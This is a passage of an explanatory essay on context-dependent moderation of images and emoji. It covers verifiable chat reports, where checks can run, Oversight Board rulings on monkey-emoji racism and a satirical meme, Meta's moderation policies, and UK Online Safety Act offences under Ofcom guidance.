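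The footballer's second message has a "sent" count of 2, so a moderator can tell that his report leaves out an earlier message. The tag on the monkey sticker gives the friend's "received" count. If it is 1, the bad news hadn't reached the friend's phone when he sent the sticker, so the sticker can't have been a reply to it. If it is 2, both messages had arrived, although the friend may not have read the second.

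The design also lets people include their own messages in a report, because the other person's phone has already confirmed receiving them. WhatsApp's description of its reports lists only the other person's messages, so this would fill a gap. The server stores only four numbers for a two-person chat, and two for each member of a group. Namavari and Ristenpart prove that nobody can falsify the order of messages or hide gaps, as long as the underlying cryptography is secure.

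Even a complete and verified conversation might not show whether the two men had called each other "monkey" since school.

### Choosing where to check

The table compares the main places where a service can check a sticker.

| Check | Context | Timing | Main errors | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At generation | Prompt, uploaded pictures, finished picture, sometimes earlier requests | Before the user gets the picture | Misses harm that depends on the chat; refuses harmless requests | The company's software reads what the user gives the generator |
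| On the server, at sending | Accounts, picture and earlier messages, if the chat isn't encrypted | Before delivery | Misreads jokes and friendships | The company's software reads everyone's chats |
| On the phone | Picture and stored messages, even in encrypted chats | Before sending or display | Misreads jokes and friendships; has to use a small model | Software reads every chat, but the company need not learn anything |
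| After a report | Whatever the report includes | After the recipient has seen it | Misses everything that nobody reports | The company sees only reported messages |

A delay matters less when generating an image than when sending one. Even the fastest setting OpenAI describes for Images 2.6 takes about six seconds to draw a picture, so users would hardly notice another second for a check, whereas they expect a chat message to arrive immediately.

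One argument for reading more of the conversation is that a check at generation can miss abuse. Monitors that read the session with the generator caught more than 90 per cent of hateful picture stories, but they can't identify a single picture of a happy monkey as abuse. The service can check again when the user sends the image. If it doesn't, and several hundred strangers send the footballer a monkey, he has to look at the stickers and report them himself.

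Besides intruding on privacy, software that reads people's chats may make them write less freely if they know about it, much as the Reddit user stopped trying ideas for fear of a warning. A company or government could also later use the same software to look for other things, such as political jokes. Reports avoid both problems, because the company learns nothing new until someone in the chat decides to tell it.

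A service can also respond more gently without reading the conversation. The University of Chicago's summary of its study recommends warnings instead of blocks where possible. An app could blur every monkey sticker from a stranger until the recipient taps it, or offer the sender a milder picture, as in the experiment that replaced emoji in offensive tweets.

The invented example can be used to estimate roughly how much blurring would help. Suppose an unnecessary blur does a tenth of the harm of a wrong block, and blurring an insult prevents half of its harm. Counting one wrong block as one unit of harm, blurring all 1,000 stickers would do 97 units of harm through the 970 harmless ones and leave 300 from the 30 insults, for a total of 397. The total is 600 if the app allows every sticker and about 79 if it checks every one in context. Blurring is therefore much less effective than the context-aware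 check, but it doesn't require anyone to read the chat. The check is better than blurring only if reading one conversation does less than about a third as much harm as one wrong block.

That comparison assumes that people pay attention to the blur. With 97 unnecessary blurs for every three useful ones, many would probably learn to tap through them without thinking. The harm of having software read a conversation also varies from person to person. Two friends exchanging animal pictures may not mind, while a journalist who uses an encrypted app to protect a source may consider it worse than any number of blocked stickers.

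## Rulings and laws that judge an image by its sender, recipient and setting

On 10 February 2026, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts from May 2025 that used the monkey emoji. Because the emoji was the same in both, the Board had to decide each case on other facts.

The first post was a short Facebook video from a user in Brazil. It showed a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the characters "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", and other text referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. The video had more than 22,000 views, and 12 people reported it.

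The second was the Instagram comment from the first section about "glorious fun" with the monkeys in the street. It appeared under an Irish user's video against racism. The writer rejected the video's message, hoped the situation would "blow up", and added more monkey emoji along with laughing and praying ones. Sixty-two people reported the comment.

### How both posts stayed up

Meta's classifiers flagged both posts as possible hateful conduct but took no action on either. They classified the Brazilian video as breaking no rule and could not identify the Irish comment's language as English with enough confidence. Users then reported both posts, but Meta did not prioritize either for human review. When those users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up. After the Board took the cases, Meta's specialists reached the opposite conclusion, and the company removed both posts in July 2025.

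Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, mistakes in applying its guidance on emoji, and problems with language and software. One software fault, which Meta says it has fixed, had sent the Brazilian post for initial assessment to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese.

Some of these failures had little to do with context. A system that can't recognise English, or that sends a Portuguese post to someone who can't read it, could also miss an explicit threat. The reviews on appeal are better evidence of difficulty in judging context. Meta asks its reviewers to consider the main post and comments too, so they had access to the facts they needed, but they still got both cases wrong.

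### The facts that settled each case

Meta's rule bans comparing people to animals based on characteristics such as race, and gives comparing Black people to apes as an example. A post must contain both a target and a comparison to break the rule, and a monkey emoji alone contains neither.

In the Brazilian case, the Board found both in the rest of the post. One text presents the two characters as football clubs, which compete for players. The other identifies the players as boys from Brazil, so the monkey stands for them. Many Brazilian players are Black, and fans have often compared Black players to monkeys. Vinícius Júnior is one of the players they have targeted, and a 2023 Rio de Janeiro state law named after him requires officials to interrupt or even end a match when a racist act occurs. Given that history, the Board read the video as a racist comparison and the emoji in the caption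 as reinforcing it.

This is the weaker of the two findings. A defender of the video could say that the monkey is there because it is in the film, and that the joke is about greedy clubs. The reply to that defence relies on the history of abuse, which is public knowledge. The reasoning did not depend on who sent or received the video, so a vision-language model that could read the text and had information about racism in football would have had most of what the Board used.

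The Irish case depended on the conversation. The comment replies to a video about teenagers shouting a racist slur at a Black woman in the street, and it uses the monkey in place of a word for people in the street. The writer opposes the video's message and looks forward to "glorious days ahead". Meta concluded that the writer wanted to harass Black people as the teenagers had. The Board agreed that the monkeys meant Black people, and also cited rising racism against people of African descent in Ireland.

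The Board also asked whether removing the posts respected freedom of expression under international human rights law, which requires a restriction to follow a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. It found the rule clear, noting that Meta's internal guidance lists the monkey and banana emoji as possible comparisons. On necessity, it decided that labels, warning screens and limits on a post's spread would not protect people well enough from posts like these, which encourage others to discriminate. It recommended gentler measures for more ambiguous posts, such as giving users a chance to reconsider what they have written. By that reasoning, blurring would suit a monkey sticker of uncertain meaning but not one that a moderator had recognised as racist abuse.

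### How often the emoji is abusive

The Board also examined the 150 public posts with the monkey emoji that drew the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram in the year to 1 October 2025. Most were videos of monkeys, memes or light-hearted pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users compared them to animals, others commented on racism, and some who appeared to be Black used the emoji about themselves or as a joke. Many of the posts about football were dehumanising and often targeted particular players. Fewer discussed or condemned racism against players.

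The share of harmful uses, p, therefore seems to be low for the emoji in general and much higher in posts about football. A filter could be stricter in football threads, but fans also post in those threads to condemn the abuse. The survey can't show how strict the filter should be, because the Board published no counts and looked only at the most popular posts, which would rarely include a lone monkey emoji under a footballer's photograph.

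The decision also cites a study by the Professional Footballers' Association, the players' union in England and Wales, and the data company Signify. They found more than 3,000 explicitly abusive tweets to players in 2020. Of these, 56 per cent were racist, and 29 per cent of the racist tweets, or roughly 490, took the form of emoji. The 29 per cent is the share of racist abuse that used emoji, so to find p, researchers would also need to know how many harmless emoji the players received.

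Rulings like these two can show which facts change a verdict and where a moderation system overlooked those facts, but they do not measure how often Meta makes mistakes or how common such cases are. The Board selected these cases to explore algospeak, the coded words or emoji people use to get past moderation. It also had far more help than a moderator has, including outside researchers and Meta's answers to its questions.

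### Why Meta removes only explicit violations automatically

Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritize removing only explicit hateful conduct, to limit wrongful removals. Meta considers this especially relevant to emoji because their meaning depends so much on context.

A second policy further restricts automatic removal. Meta used to remove hateful conduct that its systems detected, without waiting for a complaint. Since a change it announced on 7 January 2025, it generally acts only after a report from a user or one of the outside organisations it calls Trusted Partners. It makes exceptions, for example in countries in crisis.

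In terms of the cost rule, Meta treats a wrong block as a serious error, so it automatically removes only posts that are very likely to be harmful. That is reasonable for an emoji whose popular uses are mostly harmless. But it leaves ambiguous posts to user reports and human reviewers, and in these two cases 74 reports did not lead to a correct decision.

Meta has also begun to use large language models more widely for a second opinion, mainly on content that its systems have already flagged for removal. A model used this way can keep harmless posts from being removed, but it can't catch abuse that the first system missed. No language model reviewed either of the monkey posts. A second opinion of this kind probably wouldn't have helped, because the classifiers had flagged neither post for removal.

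### Meta's response to the recommendations

Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations. The Board made three recommendations in this case, and Meta had responded to them by April 2026.

| Recommendation | Status according to Meta | Meta's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the training data for hateful conduct and keep it up to date with hateful uses of emoji in all languages | Implementing in full | Consider how to share findings with the Board confidentially; Meta says it already updates the data, generally every day |
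| Coordinate existing measures against hateful campaigns, to protect people whom posts target without naming | Work Meta already does | No further updates |
| Monitor abusive emoji before, during and after major sporting events | Implementing in full | Set up working groups for events and, where needed, look for abuse before users report it |

The label "implementing in full" overstates the first answer. The Board had asked for detailed results of an audit, and Meta promised only to consider how to share what it had learned. The third answer has more substance, because Meta may bring back some of the automatic detection it gave up in 2025 during a World Cup. Meta would then be using the date as context, since an ambiguous monkey is more likely to be an insult during a tournament.

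Meta also plans to use more advanced AI, which it expects to be better at understanding code words, slang and the meanings of emoji. Running this AI on posts the classifiers have passed could catch abuse that a second check on removals can't. Meta gives no figures for the AI's accuracy. It will also train its classifiers on some of the AI's decisions, which could pass on the AI's mistakes.

Some of Meta's rules already depend on the recipient. When a case is escalated to its specialists, Meta removes mass harassment that reaches a person through their inbox or profile, including objectionable content about race. A specialist can therefore consider 500 monkeys posted under a footballer's photograph as a group.

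Meta also promised to act, where it can, on copies of the Brazilian video that appear "in the same context". Hash matching can find the copies but can't check whether the context is the same.

### A meme that context saved

In the monkey cases, context made an ordinary emoji abusive. The Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* describes the opposite case, in which most Board members considered a picture acceptable even though it contained a hateful sentence.

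In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating character has to choose between two red buttons. A Turkish flag replaced the character's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie", and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". The user put a thinking-face emoji before the cartoon.

Two moderators reviewed the comment and decided that it broke two different rules, one on hate speech and one on cruelty to victims. Facebook removed the comment under the cruelty rule, then upheld the removal on appeal under the hate speech rule without telling the user that the reason had changed.

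The majority of the Board accepted that the second sentence, taken by itself, attacked Armenians. But Facebook allowed people to repeat hate speech in order to condemn it, and the majority relied on four facts to show that the user was doing so:

1. People commonly use this cartoon to point out contradictions, not to support the options on the buttons.
2. The flag shows whose contradiction it is.
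3. The Turkish government disputes that the killings were genocide, so the cartoon matched a real political position.
4. People often use the thinking-face emoji sarcastically.

Facebook had argued that the sweating character could be condemning or embracing the two statements. A minority of the Board also found the user's intention unclear, and thought satire should at least make its target obvious. The majority replied that satire loses its effect if people have to announce what they mean.

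Little of this came from the conversation. The cartoon was a reply to a picture, unrelated to Armenia, of a person in a niqab with a caption about prisoners. The setting mattered mainly when the majority assessed the risk to Armenians, which it thought was low partly because the page had an international audience. A model with information about the cartoon's usual meaning and Turkey's position could have reached the majority's reading without the thread. But its output could just as easily have matched the minority's view, since the Board's members disagreed after examining the same facts.

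The Board recommended that moderators get enough time to consult local experts about possible satire. It also wanted users to be able to say in an appeal that an exception applies to their post. Meta committed to allowing this in *Adding Context to User Appeals*. Users can then explain a joke to a moderator without spoiling it for readers, but dishonest users can also claim they were joking.

### Two offences that depend on the recipient

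Criminal law can also treat the same picture differently depending on who sends it, to whom and why. The United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* created two such offences, which came into force on 31 January 2024.

The first is sending flashing images to harm people with epilepsy. The images must be capable of causing a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy, and the sender must have no reasonable excuse. One of two further conditions must also hold:

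- **An audience:** it is reasonably foreseeable that someone with epilepsy will be among the viewers, and the sender intends such a person to suffer harm.
- **A particular person:** the sender knows or suspects that someone has epilepsy, believes that this person will or might see the images, and intends them to suffer harm.

Harm here means a seizure, alarm or distress. Someone who makes a flashing disco ball sticker and sends it to friends planning a party commits no offence under this section, even if one friend has a seizure, because the sender didn't intend harm. Posting the same sticker under an epilepsy charity's announcement in the hope of causing seizures could meet the first condition, and sending it to a classmate with epilepsy for the same reason could meet the second. Software that measures how fast a sticker flashes can't detect the sender's intent.

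The second offence, often called cyberflashing, applies in England and Wales. A person commits it by intentionally sending someone a photograph or film of anyone's genitals, either intending to cause the recipient alarm, distress or humiliation, or seeking sexual gratification and being reckless about whether the recipient will feel any of these. It is therefore a crime to send such a photograph to frighten a stranger, but not for a patient to send the same photograph to a doctor for a diagnosis.

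For this offence, the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers any image that appears to be a photograph, including one made with computer graphics. It therefore covers a realistic generated picture but not an obvious cartoon of the same thing, even if the cartoon upsets the recipient just as much. Neither of the Board's decisions depended on how anyone had made the images. The monkey is a standard emoji, the video was a film clip with added text, and the meme was an edited cartoon.

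### What context a service has to consider

Online services have to take down illegal content once they know about it, so they need to judge a sender's intention long before a court could. Under the *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, content counts as illegal if a service has reasonable grounds to infer that the sender did what the offence describes and had the required state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. This standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal court requires.

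The guidance has opposite starting points for the two offences.

| | Flashing images | Genital images |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | No intent to harm | Intent or recklessness |
| What can change it | Signs that the sender knew a likely viewer might have epilepsy | Evidence of consent, or a service where people commonly send such pictures without prior agreement |
| Earlier messages listed as available | None | No more than three |

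These assumptions make sense as estimates of p, though Ofcom doesn't present them that way. Most flashing images are probably harmless, while a picture of genitals sent without evidence of consent is probably unwelcome. A warning for people with epilepsy also rules out an inference of intent to harm, so careful senders can easily protect themselves, but malicious senders could add the same warning.

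The assumption about genital images has become more important because services now have to act earlier. Since 8 January 2026, according to the UK government, dating apps and social media platforms have had to take steps to stop cyberflashing before users see the pictures. In *New priority offences* (2026), Ofcom also tells services to assess the risk of cyberflashing separately from other harms. A check before delivery can't use the recipient's complaint, so it has to rely on the picture, the earlier messages and the starting assumption. If two partners agreed in person to exchange such pictures, the check could block a picture that both wanted.

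The limit of three messages reflects data minimisation, the principle that a service should process no more personal data than it needs. Three messages may be too few, and they may be the wrong ones, because Ofcom mentions later messages as possible evidence of a sender's intent but includes only earlier ones in its list of available information. For flashing images, services have to infer the sender's intent from the surrounding context, but the list for those images includes no surrounding messages. Services may use other information that they hold lawfully, but a service that kept to the lists would depend heavily on what recipients reported.

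The guidance on abuse is more relevant to the monkey sticker. It asks services to consider humour, friendly relationships and the immediate context of a post. For offences covering threats, abuse likely to cause alarm and the stirring up of hatred, a service should read only enough messages to tell what kind of thread it is. Ofcom acknowledges that abuse is particularly hard to distinguish from banter when nobody has complained. A complaint can describe the relationship between the two people, which experiments on text comments left out. But it doesn't prove that the post was illegal, and some people make false complaints to silence others. For several offences, including the one on flashing images, Ofcom gives no examples of illegal posts because so much depends on context.

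Ofcom tells services to treat a forwarded picture as new content and to consider the state of mind of the person who forwarded it. Some material, such as child abuse images, is illegal whoever sends it.

Consent is harder to establish from a report, because the evidence is often in the recipient's messages. If someone asked for an intimate photograph and later reported it, a reviewer who saw only the sender's messages would not see the request, and Ofcom's starting assumption would count against the sender.
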